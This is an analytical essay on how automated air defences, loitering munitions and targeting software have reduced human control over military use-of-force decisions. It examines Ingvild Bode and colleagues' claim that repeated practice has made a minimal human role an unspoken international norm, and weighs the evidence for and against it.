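# Reduced human control over use-of-force decisions: how it became a norm and why states may regard it as appropriate

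## Human control over the use of force, and the claim that less of it has become normal

Human control over the use of force is the ability of people to understand, decide on and change when, where and against whom a military applies force. Weapon designers began to automate part of this work in air defences in the 1960s, because crews could not react fast enough to missiles flying low over water. Militaries have since adopted software in drones and in the planning of attacks. The political scientist Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and her colleagues argue that this long practice has created an unwritten norm, meaning a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour. Under this norm, a person must take part in a decision to use force, but their part can be small.

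A ship's last-ditch gun can leave a person very little time to intervene. On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, fired a missile that came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, says the missile was seconds from impact at that range. The Phalanx can search for an incoming object, evaluate it, track it, fire at it and judge whether the shots destroyed it, without a person carrying out any of those steps. When the gun is in automatic mode, a sailor who suspects that the target is a friendly aircraft has a few seconds to stop an engagement the system has already selected, knowing that a wrong veto lets a real missile through. The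 official who confirmed the Gravely engagement would not comment on why the ship had used this gun, so the episode is evidence of how little time the crew had, but not of how they used it.

An automatic gun fires unless someone decides it should not, but farther from the ship the captain has to decide to fire, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming ballistic missile (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*).

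### The loop, and what counts as autonomous

Specialists describe these arrangements by a person's place in a decision "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. A human out of the loop neither approves nor stops attacks once the weapon is active.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in the decision process but very little of what that person can do. Air defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide, whether they are in the loop or on it, according to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. One of her examples is the Crotale, a French air defence system whose operator she places on the loop. In the description she quotes, the operator has a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor, but this option does not include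 a veto over the target.

Official policy also relies on the labels less than public debate suggests. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States has no requirement for a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials and commentators often cite one. The relevant US directive calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the 2012 wording quoted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

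An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. By this definition, such weapons have existed for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missiles and Harpy-type loitering munitions (expendable armed drones that wait over an area, find a target and destroy it by striking it) as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. Governments tend to prefer a stricter definition. In a June 2013 speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom had no "fully autonomous" weapons, but that a limited number of defensive systems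 could run in automatic mode, with a person always involved in setting the parameters.

So whether a gun counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the speaker's definition. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told a British parliamentary inquiry that the debate over full autonomy leaves out the possibility that a military could reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level by handing over more functions, even if not all of them. Bode's claim concerns this partial handover and does not depend on which definition of autonomy is accepted.

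It also extends beyond weapons. A decision support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people, who formally decide. Such a system fires nothing, so definitions of autonomous weapons don't cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that a definition limited to the munition leaves out the software layer where the lethal decision actually takes place.

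### The steps of a targeting decision

In a simple version, an attack has six steps: find, identify, select, approve, strike and assess. Militaries use finer divisions. UNIDIR's list includes gathering intelligence, analysing the context, checking that the attack will discriminate between military and civilian objects, and weighing civilian harm. The institute asked whether human control is equally necessary at each stage.

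Finding means picking out objects that deserve attention. A person decides where to point a sensor and for how long, and that may be all they do. Nobody at later steps will consider an object the sensor misses.

Identifying an object means establishing what it is, such as an airliner or a fighter. Bode notes that designers of air defences have automated this step too. The operator then reads a label on a screen and, without another source of information, can do little except repeat it. A similar problem arises in selection, when someone chooses which objects to attack, in what order and with what weapon. A person who picks from a ranked list has made a choice, but may not know why the software included those candidates and left out others.

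Official assurances usually concern the approval step. In an interview in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode described a supervisor who receives an output that identifies a target to attack and must answer yes or no, sometimes within ten seconds. She thinks that is hardly enough time to verify the target independently, and asks whether the supervisor is exercising control or rubber-stamping the output.

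The situation can change during the strike. The anti-personnel loitering munitions in Bode's sample can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, and the operator may not know the precise target at launch. An option to abort helps only if somebody is watching and the radio link holds. The last step is assessment, when someone works out what the weapon hit and decides whether to fire again. If the evidence for that comes from the same sensors and classification as before, an early mistake can look like a success.

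A person can also have a large effect without being present at the moment of attack. A commander who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes, in open sea, against objects with the speed and heading of a missile, has already made most of the important decisions. UNIDIR recorded the view of some participants in the debate that good design and reliable testing can supply enough control with nobody in the loop for each attack. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defences, accepts that limits on the weapon and its surroundings matter, but calls the interaction between operator and machine at the point of use the decisive element. Anyone who counts the commander's prior limits as control will therefore find more of it in existing weapons than Bode and Watts do.

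### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence wrote that once an unmanned aircraft could find and report targets, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed the relevant legal principles. Ministers later assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

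In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 argued that it cannot be sufficient for humans to set some of a weapon's parameters, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set none. It asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is a proposed target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later summarised the point by saying that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

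UNIDIR credits the group with coining the phrase, which spread quickly. In May 2014 states held a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Many welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, report that most delegations in the later Geneva talks stressed the importance of human control, including some that did not endorse a formal requirement.

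The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed partly because it was vague. UNIDIR noticed that speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Governments can endorse the phrase whether they mean careful design or a human decision on every target. What would make control meaningful is still in dispute.

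International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, does not settle the question of human control over the use of force. Three of its rules call for judgement. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The advocacy group Article 36 argued that applying the proportionality rule takes moral judgement because no formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive.

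None of these rules explicitly requires a human to control a weapon. Article 36 conceded that existing law does not explicitly prohibit fully autonomous weapons or require meaningful human control over each attack. UNIDIR reads the law as implying some level of human judgement. The British government of the day held that the existing rules were sufficient and opposed a new treaty. Even if the law implies human judgement, it does not specify how much, which leaves room for practice to determine the amount.

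### The claim

UNIDIR also suggested in 2014 that researchers examine how much human oversight highly automatic weapons such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome really have, and why their use had not raised widespread concern. Bode's work in effect answers these questions.

She acknowledges that governments have repeatedly committed themselves to human control, in principles agreed at the UN and in political declarations, and she describes this commitment as a soft legal norm. But the declarations leave the required quality of control unclear, and she argues that the way states design and use weapons has filled the gap. The resulting norm "appears to accept a reduced form of human control" as appropriate. Nobody intended this norm, which built up over decades as various states added one automated function after another.

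*Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a research team's progress report to its funder on the EU database CORDIS, describes the norm as having "a minimum quality". The norm gives humans a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and those who share it see this diminished capacity to decide as "appropriate" and "normal".

The norm still requires a low minimum of human control, and a weapon with nobody in or on the loop might fall below it. It concerns specific decisions to use force, so a government could tightly control its rules of engagement and the decision to go to war and still fit the description. Bode and Watts define norms by what a particular group of actors considers suitable in a particular context, so "appropriate" does not mean that everyone thinks the norm is right. Bode finds it alarming, and in the interview with Ruigrok draws a comparison with slavery, which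 was once a norm in this sense.

The claim comes largely from one research group. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, treated norms as standards of appropriateness. From August 2020, the European Research Council funded Bode's AutoNorms project with about €1.5 million. Bode and Watts wrote of an "unspoken norm" in 2021, based on evidence from air defences, and by 2025 Bode had extended the argument to loitering munitions and decision support. The team says its publications on the finding include nine journal articles, a book and two policy reports, but these do not confirm it independently because they come from the same project. Bode and Watts also published their report with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and used it to recommend new international law.

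Much of the practice is secret, so the team relies on manufacturers' brochures, press releases, reports on failures and informal conversations with officials. It cannot watch Russian or Chinese exercises. Outsiders support parts of the account. Americans for Responsible Innovation agree that weapons that engage targets without a trigger pull for each shot have been in service for decades, and UNIDIR agrees that they met little resistance. Neither point shows what states believe the human role should be.

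### Three questions for the evidence

Whether the human role has shrunk depends on what one compares it with. Bode and Watts call control "meaningless" in two senses: operators cannot deliberate because of the system's speed and complexity, and control has come to mean less over time. An observer can check the first claim by looking at a single weapon and its crew, but the second requires a comparison with earlier practice. If engineers built a gun because sailors could not react to a sea-skimming missile in time, the earlier alternative may have been a poorly defended ship, and no careful human decision was lost. The case that the human role has shrunk is much stronger when a machine generates a list of human targets that analysts once compiled by hand.

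*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode 2023) distinguishes normality, what seems usual because people do it repeatedly, from normativity, what ought to be done. Widespread and unremarkable use is decent evidence that states see the smaller human role as normal. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that Bode cites, though the count does not show what task each state gives the operator.

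Whether states see reduced human control as right is the hardest of the three questions to answer, and whether the practice can be called a norm depends on it. A navy may run its guns in automatic mode every day and regard that as a regrettable necessity, or as an exception that is tolerable only at sea and against missiles. A government's silence is as consistent with indifference, or with never having considered the matter, as it is with approval. Statements by officials would be better evidence if they defended the small human role as sufficient, gave reasons for it, or held it up as a model for other weapons.

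## How repeated practice can create a norm without an agreement

Most accounts of how international norms arise begin with people who argue for them. In the best-known account, which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998, advocates first try to convince governments that certain conduct is right or wrong. Once a critical mass of states accepts the idea, others follow, partly because they care how they look to their peers. Finally, people take the norm for granted and no longer argue about it.

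The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits this sequence fairly well. Armies used these mines widely from the Second World War, public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and a treaty banned them in 1997. Bode and Huelss (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, give these dates but focus more on the decades before public discussion began. During that time armies designed mines, taught soldiers to lay them and laid them, and the people involved presumably had some idea of what counted as doing it properly. Finnemore and Sikkink's sequence starts too late to explain where such ideas came from. Bode and Huelss find a similar lag between use and public debate for submarines, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions.

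In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and fellow political scientist Hendrik Huelss had already made two objections to the standard account. One is that researchers look for norms where states debate them. Later scholars complicated that account's sequence by studying how states dispute a norm's meaning after adopting it, but they too mostly studied what states said. Researchers using either approach would miss a norm that formed in a training centre.

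The other objection is that researchers have concentrated on fundamental norms, such as human rights, which define what is morally right. The 2018 article adds procedural norms, which define the right way to do a task inside an organisation. Military examples include efficiency and obedience to orders. Antje Wiener, a scholar of norms, had put standard procedures at the bottom of a hierarchy, where they implement fundamental norms and provoke little ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss think procedures can also change what a fundamental norm means in practice. Because hardly anyone disputes a procedure, few people will notice the change. For example, if the law requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify a target, and a unit's procedure allows ten seconds for this, the unit will treat only the steps it can complete in ten seconds as feasible.

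### From a design choice to a standard

According to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, Bode traces the norm on human control to three activities: designing weapons, training people to operate them and using them. Her work with Huelss adds a fourth, judging new systems by old ones.

The process starts when designers give a task to the machine. Bode and Huelss illustrate this with the target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. In current weapons, the profile is a pattern of sensor data, such as a radar signature or a heat shape. A broader profile misses fewer real targets but includes more objects that nobody meant to hit. A military that most fears missing a target will prefer a broad profile. Choosing the profile therefore means deciding how many wrong engagements are tolerable, perhaps years before any operator uses the weapon. The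 design also limits what the operator can see and change. In speaking notes for a UN meeting, Bode (2026) calls this neglected part of control "human agency", meaning people's capacity to act intentionally and affect outcomes.

Training then prepares people for the work that remains. Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, notes that manuals and courses set some procedures, but that people more often develop them where no guidelines exist or when they depart from existing ones. He quotes a British inquiry into an American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An instructor can teach all this as what a competent crew does, without considering whether such trust is morally right.

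Reduced human control becomes routine with repeated use. Recruits who have never worked any other way have nothing to compare it with. Bode and Huelss think that when many people repeat similar practices over a long period, they can come to see those practices as normal, then acceptable, and perhaps even desirable.

In the last step, the usual arrangement becomes the standard for judging later systems. A procurement official might ask whether a new weapon gives its operator as much control as the old one did, without asking whether the old one gave enough. Competition adds pressure, according to the 2018 article, because once one military has gained an advantage from automation, others feel they must follow. According to Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, some governments at the UN talks have already held up existing weapons as a gold standard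 of human control.

The first three steps are easy to believe because they happen in almost any organisation that buys machines. They explain how a small human role becomes normal. Only the last step involves a judgement about how things ought to be, and the 2018 article says only that what is useful and efficient "could" become the standard of what is right. This caution is reasonable because the article describes itself as the outline of a research programme, but the last step still needs evidence beyond the theory.

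Practice can also favour human control. The same article points out that militaries are organised around control, which makes many officers reluctant to give it up. The US military cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes after investing heavily in them, and the article quotes an observer who saw "a cultural disinclination" to hand attack decisions to software. That reluctance is also a procedural norm. The theory explains how practice can set a standard, but it does not predict whether that standard will favour more or less human control.

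### When the usual becomes the right thing to do

Huelss has done most to explain how a habit could become a standard. He separates legal norms, which prohibit, and ethical norms, which prescribe, from procedural norms. People usually agree on a legal or ethical norm first and then try to make behaviour match it, whereas with a procedural norm the behaviour comes first. He defines normal action statistically, as the average, or what most people do, and argues that this average can set a framework for appropriate action without relying on law or ethics. This reversed order is also the main theme of his later article, *Norms are what machines make of them*, which borrows from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault used "normation" for the effect of a rule fixed in advance and "normalisation" for the way a standard emerges from the average.

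On a road with a speed limit of 50, nearly everyone may drive at 60 without anyone having agreed on that speed. At first, 60 is only the average. If drivers begin to hoot at anyone who keeps to 50, that is evidence that 60 has become a norm, because they expect others to drive as they do and think it wrong not to.

Huelss says little about the equivalent of the hooting. He writes that once people have established a way of doing things, it shows itself in an understanding of what is appropriate. But a sceptic would want to know whether and when this happens. Bode and Huelss concede in 2024 that how the normal becomes normative needs further, detailed study.

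Huelss also uses "normal" for what a machine calculates to be normal behaviour among people under surveillance. An American surveillance programme called SKYNET analysed data on 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan and looked for unusual patterns. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of travel and calls that were part of his reporting. In Huelss's view, such a programme lets an algorithm determine who counts as a legitimate target. However, the case does not show how much human control officers regard as normal, and the programme did not automate the decision to kill.

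### Norms that form out of public view

Bode distinguishes practices of saying, such as speeches and legal arguments, from practices of doing, such as designing and operating a weapon. She treats this distinction as a simplification, since most activities involve both. Engineers and crews do most of the design and operation where outsiders cannot watch. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a conference paper, argues that norms can emerge from practices that nobody puts into words.

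Such practices leave few records. Bode and Huelss recommend interviews and participant observation, which other researchers already use to study diplomats and peacekeepers. Bode's own account of human control takes air defence as its main case. For it, she attended the UN talks on autonomous weapons from 2017 to 2021, interviewed experts between 2017 and 2020, and relied on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of four that had been involved in serious failures. She could watch people directly at the UN meetings, but those meetings consist of discussion, so her evidence about silent practice is mostly indirect.

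A norm also needs a group of people who share it. In *Emergent Normativity* (2024), an article on autonomous weapons, Bode uses the idea of communities of practice, a term from research on learning for people who acquire a common sense of good work by doing the work together, as apprentices do. Designers, instructors and operators could come to share a view of what a good operator does in this way, without any government adopting it. Technology companies may also belong to such a community. Bode and Huelss point to the growing number of small, specialised firms that make military AI, especially for decision support, and argue that these firms shape norms both when they design their products and when they advise governments.

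The idea makes a silent norm more plausible but limits its initial reach. Huelss accepts that norms which arise in practice at first matter only locally. A missile battery, a software firm and a drone unit could each have its own sense of what is appropriate. For these to become a norm among states, something has to connect the groups, such as arms exports that come with training, joint exercises or officer exchanges. Evidence of these connections would probably support Bode's claim more than another example of a weapon that leaves its operator little to do.

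### How this differs from customary law

Lawyers use the concept of custom to explain how conduct can create rules without a treaty. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law". The practice must be general and consistent, and states must follow it in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Heads of state walk on a red carpet in most capitals they visit, but this is not custom in the legal sense because nobody thinks the law requires it.

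Bode distinguishes "state practice" in this legal sense from "state practices", which are patterned ways of doing things. These practices need not be uniform, and the people involved need not hold any belief about the law. She argues that a purely legal vocabulary would leave out much of what states do with drones and automated weapons, because those practices fail both legal tests, even though they may change what states consider acceptable. The 2018 article adds that very few states develop or use the most advanced systems, which makes custom even slower to form.

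Her 2023 article describes two overlapping orders. The legal order consists of treaties, resolutions and established custom. The normative order is wider, and includes the accepted interpretations of those rules as well as social understandings that have no basis in law. States have a fairly reliable guide to one another's behaviour when the two orders match, but governments can choose among more arguments for using force when they diverge. Air University Press' *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* reviews Bode and Huelss's 2022 book of the same title. It summarises the book's main argument as being that international law leaves the norms on the use of force open, and that practice is more likely to shape them because autonomous weapons have outpaced regulation. The reviewer calls this a novel contribution.

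It is reasonable to drop the requirement of a legal belief, since most social norms have nothing to do with law. But that requirement separated rules from habits, so something has to replace it. The red carpet is a social norm, though not a legal one, because a host who left it out would give offence. Bode's claim would similarly need evidence that militaries regard a small human role as proper and would object to a different arrangement.

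### The parallel case of targeted killing

Bode compares human control with targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a particular person who is not in its custody. Before the September 2001 attacks, most states, including the United States, publicly condemned the practice. Since then, several governments have acknowledged, openly or by implication, that they kill suspected terrorists or members of armed groups. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, allies approved, as did UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, who said that justice had been done. Bode concludes that targeted killing has come to seem more appropriate, largely because people regard it as effective.

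Bode sees limits to the acceptance of targeted killing. She counts seven states that regularly carry out such killings, although she names eight: the United States, Britain, Israel, Turkey, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Libya and the United Arab Emirates. Israel and the United States account for most of the practice, and many other states have said nothing about it. The practice has gained acceptance only against armed groups and terrorist suspects. The controversy over the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 suggests that this acceptance does not extend to high state officials. Bode thinks the norm against assassination is intact in outline, and that neither Israel nor the United States would accept that every state may carry out targeted killings.

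Far more states use automated air defences than carry out targeted killings, so the number of states involved is much less of a problem for her claim about human control. But the comparison also weakens that claim, because the states that kill suspects have justified the practice at length. They appeal to self-defence, and argue that they may act where the host state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Other governments can accept or reject this argument, and researchers can record their responses. States have offered no similar justification for the small human role. Bode and Watts write that policymakers understand that norm implicitly and do not state it.

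It is also doubtful that practice alone made targeted killing acceptable. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues that politics, more than technology, drove the rise of both drones and targeted killings. Bode replies that politics and technology are too entangled to analyse separately. She grants, however, that drones had been available for some time before 2001, and that the September 11 attacks removed some of the social constraints on using them. Drones were therefore accepted only after the attacks and a long public argument. Automated air defence spread without any comparable argument, so targeted killing cannot show that practice without public debate is enough to create a norm.

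### Shared norm or shared constraint

Many militaries may give operators a small role because they face the same physical problem, which can happen without any norm. If a missile appears over the horizon seconds before impact, any navy that wants to survive will automate its response, whatever it believes about human control. The number of states with such weapons may therefore reflect only how common the problem is.

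The two explanations predict different things when speed matters less. If speed is the only reason for the operator's small role, we would expect designers to give the operator more to do when a target moves slowly or a weapon can wait for hours. If the role stays small even then, something else must explain it, possibly a norm. Loitering munitions and software that proposes targets are therefore better tests than the last-ditch gun on a ship. They are still imperfect, because other constraints can also limit the operator's role. For example, an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and a commander may have too few analysts to check every proposed target.

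Practice theorists would reply that the constraint is partly social, because designers choose the target profile and the error rate, and governments choose to put a ship where it needs an automatic gun. Huelss says that technology creates the conditions for certain practices but does not determine what people do. This is a good answer for error rates and screen layouts, which could easily have been different. It is much weaker for the speed of an incoming missile, which the defender cannot control.

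### What silence can show

Silence is evidence of approval only if the silent party knew about the practice and had a reason to object. This is a difficulty for Bode's emphasis on hidden practice, because the better a military conceals how its operators work, the weaker the silence of other states is as evidence that they approve. Insiders know about the practice, but they may stay silent to protect their careers.

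Some scholars treat a state's silence about targeted killing as tacit support, while others hold that it cannot prove a change in the law. Bode concludes that such silence merely adds to the uncertainty. She makes a stronger claim about human control. According to the Asser Institute's summary of her lecture, public debate has mostly ignored the emerging norm, has occasionally acknowledged it in positive terms, and has "as a result" validated it.

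This difference may be defensible. The delegates at the UN talks meet specifically to discuss human control over weapons, and many of their governments own automated air defences. Given that task and knowledge, their silence about existing weapons is more significant than a government's failure to comment on a drone strike in a distant country. But a diplomat might also avoid the subject because her instructions cover only future weapons, or because she hopes to keep the owners of air defences in the talks. Finding out which explanation is right would require interviews with delegates.

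### What would count for and against the claim

The theory has a category for nearly every way in which public debate can respond to an existing practice. Bode and Huelss list four, which Bode first drew from cases of arms control:

- Negative acknowledgement: participants criticise the practice, which gives the best chance of changing it.
- Positive acknowledgement: they approve of it, and practitioners then carry on with more confidence.
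- Collision: new rules and old practices exist side by side, as with the two nuclear treaties, one allowing a few states to keep their weapons and the other prohibiting them.
- Ignorance, sometimes wilful: nobody raises the practice, and it continues.

Several of these can happen at once. The scheme is useful for describing a negotiation, but nothing delegates say could refute it. Even if they criticised a practice and it then changed, a defender of the theory could conclude that a norm had existed and lost its influence. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues expect that without global regulation, state practices will continue to shape the norms of warfare. This forecast is also hard to disprove, because practices could shape norms by strengthening human control as well as by weakening it.

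According to the general theory, practices can create norms, though Bode adds that not every practice does. Evidence could hardly refute this, because "can" allows for any result. Her claim about human control is easier to test because it says that a particular group of people regards a small human role as appropriate, and an observer could look for five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
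|---|---|---|
| Justification | Officials defend a brief veto as sufficient, even for attacks that leave time for more | Officials defend it only as a necessity, and only against fast missiles |
| Criticism | Officers dismiss calls for a larger human role as bad practice | Officers complain that the role is too small, and their superiors treat the complaint as fair |
| Sanction | Superiors excuse operators who follow the machine and reprimand those who delay in order to check | Superiors blame commanders who gave operators too little time or information |
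| Surprise | A system that asks more of its operator strikes buyers as odd | Commanders or ministers are shocked to learn how little operators can do |
| Redesign | Designers keep the role small after the technical reason for it has gone | Designers enlarge the role after accidents, or when better sensors allow more time |

None of these would be conclusive on its own. A minister's shock would show that the norm had not reached the top of government, but crews might still hold it.

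Huelss's one piece of evidence about sanction is that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was cleared of wrongdoing because it had followed procedures, and the military kept the Patriot in service. Huelss infers that a procedural norm of acceptable human control had emerged. But an inquiry may clear a crew simply because punishing people for obeying instructions would be unfair, even if the instructions were bad. It would be more informative to know whether the military later changed the procedures and, if so, whether it did so because it thought the crew had too little control or only because the system had misidentified an aircraft.

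The theorists have several replies to the demand for such evidence. One is that secrecy hides it. This is a fair explanation for gaps in the record, but the gaps don't support the theorists' claim. Another reply is that the normal and the normative are closely linked. Bode and Huelss consider it typically infeasible to separate the two in empirical work, and distinguish them mainly for analysis. If they are right, the frequency of a practice is evidence of both, and almost any habit would qualify as a norm. But in ordinary life people can often tell the two apart by watching what happens to someone who behaves differently.

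Researchers also disagree about the position from which to judge a practice. Bode and Watts call the norm they describe "deeply problematic", but maintain that practitioners find it appropriate. *How Can We Criticize International Practices?* (2019) distinguishes social from pragmatic critique and argues that a researcher has to choose between them because they rest on opposed assumptions about knowledge. The choice affects any test of Bode's claim, because a researcher who claims to see what practitioners take for granted can discount an officer who says that no such norm exists, while one who relies on practitioners' own judgements has to take the denial seriously.

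The theorists' best reply is that "appropriate" has a broad meaning, which Bode uses to cover what works as well as what is just. This makes the claim much easier to support, since militaries plainly believe that automatic defences work. But it is also a weaker claim, because an officer can think a ten-second veto is the most effective arrangement available and still regard it as too little control over a decision to kill.

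Huelss argues that procedural norms are powerful because legal and ethical norms are vague, abstract and distant, and people at work need something definite to follow. An operator will follow the procedure whether or not anyone believes it gives her enough control. A small human role could therefore spread and last for decades only because it is efficient, even if no state regarded it as right.

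## What catalogues of weapons in service show about the operator's role

Manufacturers describe their weapons in public to sell them, and often mention what the operator does. Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts have collected these descriptions in two catalogues. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2021) covers 28 systems, and *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2023) covers 24 munitions. Bode and Watts interpreted the entries in two accompanying reports. The catalogues matter to Bode's claim because they cover more than a few well-known weapons, and because they include loitering munitions, which can wait for a target and so put less time pressure on their operators.

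### How Watts and Bode chose and described the weapons

The air defence catalogue contains eleven close-in weapons, such as the Phalanx, that protect a ship or base at short range, eleven systems that use missiles to defend a wider area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts wanted examples of each type, from the countries that lead in developing autonomous weapons, and from the 1970s to the present. Twelve of the 28 systems are American or Russian. Bode and Watts included the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome partly because others had called them unproblematic, and the Aegis, Buk and Tor partly because crews had shot down airliners with them. Because they chose the systems this way, the sample is useful for finding out what arrangements exist but cannot show how common each one is.

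Other researchers had already scored larger numbers of weapons. The Stockholm institute SIPRI scored 56 air defence systems for autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and the political scientist Heather Roff scored 284 weapons of many kinds on 18 capabilities. Watts and Bode mostly describe weapons and quote sources instead. Each entry covers the weapon's manufacturer, users, history, range, targets and later upgrades, and what the maker, analysts and journalists have written about its automated functions.

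The entries also include response time, which is how long the system can take from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets it can track or engage at once. Both are rough indicators of human control. Watts and Bode took the data from brochures, press releases, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases. They dropped some systems, such as Russia's A-135, for lack of public information, and the entries they kept have gaps. The Phalanx's response time, for example, is marked "No Data Available".

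At least 60 states have operated one or more of the 28 systems. SIPRI's estimate that 89 states operate air defences covers a wider range of systems. Bode still relied on that estimate in 2025, but it dates from 2017 and so leaves out any state that has bought its first system since. Bode and Watts cite a narrower estimate of about 2,000 close-in weapons on the ships of more than 45 states, which may be more relevant to the argument about automation.

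The second catalogue covers three loitering munitions that attack radars, eight that attack armoured vehicles and thirteen that attack people. At least 16 states have acquired them. Not all were in service, since Taiwan did not expect its Chien Hsiang to become operational until after 2025. Watts and Bode also used images and reports from social media for these weapons.

### From controller to supervisor

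Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War tracked enemy aircraft by hand. The US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead of the aircraft to aim, but the gunner still had to keep the aircraft in his sights and decide to fire. Radar gave crews earlier warning, but they still made these decisions themselves. In Britain, headquarters staff filtered and plotted the radar reports before passing them to the fighter squadrons.

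Computers then began to take over the work between the radar and the weapon. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) traces this to SAGE, an American air defence network whose operators at first ordered the appropriate defences to engage. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units, with nobody in between. The US Navy began work on a smaller version for its ships in 1956. Bode dates the first air defences with autonomous technologies somewhat later, to the 1960s.

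Navies automated the final step, opening fire, when they faced missiles that flew low over the sea. Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with such missiles in 1967. France's Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980.

In automatic mode, the Phalanx's search radar picks up a missile at about ten miles. The software starts tracking it and assigns it a priority. At about five miles a second radar locks on, and at about two miles the gun opens fire. It fires until it has stopped the missile, then turns to the next one. The machine now does all the following, aiming and firing that the wartime gunner did. The sailor chooses the mode, watches and can intervene.

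Bode and Watts place such roles on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the next three levels, in descending order, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests, approve a target that the program has selected, or have a limited time to veto its choice. At the bottom, they have no part in the attack. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, approval becomes in effect a veto. Approval is then as limited in time as a veto, but if the operator does not respond, a system that needs approval does not fire, whereas one that allows only a veto does.

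Watts and Bode have weaker evidence for the Crotale than for the Phalanx. They describe the Crotale's operator as having a time-restricted veto, but the trade website they quote describes only an override of the software's choice of sensor, not who fires. Other analysts they cite do call the engagement cycle automatic. The quoted passage also describes the Crotale Next Generation, introduced in 1990, so it cannot show how much control crews had over the original model.

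Some upgrades in the catalogues gave operators new ways to identify targets or engage them by hand, which does not fit a steady decline in human control. In 1999 the US Navy installed a new version of the Phalanx, the Block 1B, with control stations that let operators see and identify a target before engaging it. The manufacturer says that this is for helicopters and fast boats at sea, and for confirming incoming threats on land. Early Block 1B guns needed a person to point them at small boats. When the Netherlands modernised its Goalkeeper guns, they became faster at detecting targets, but their operators also gained a console for tracking and engaging fast boats by hand. Finland's upgraded Crotales have a thermal camera. A sales manager at the manufacturer, Thales, said that radar shows only that something is flying, while the camera lets the crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone.

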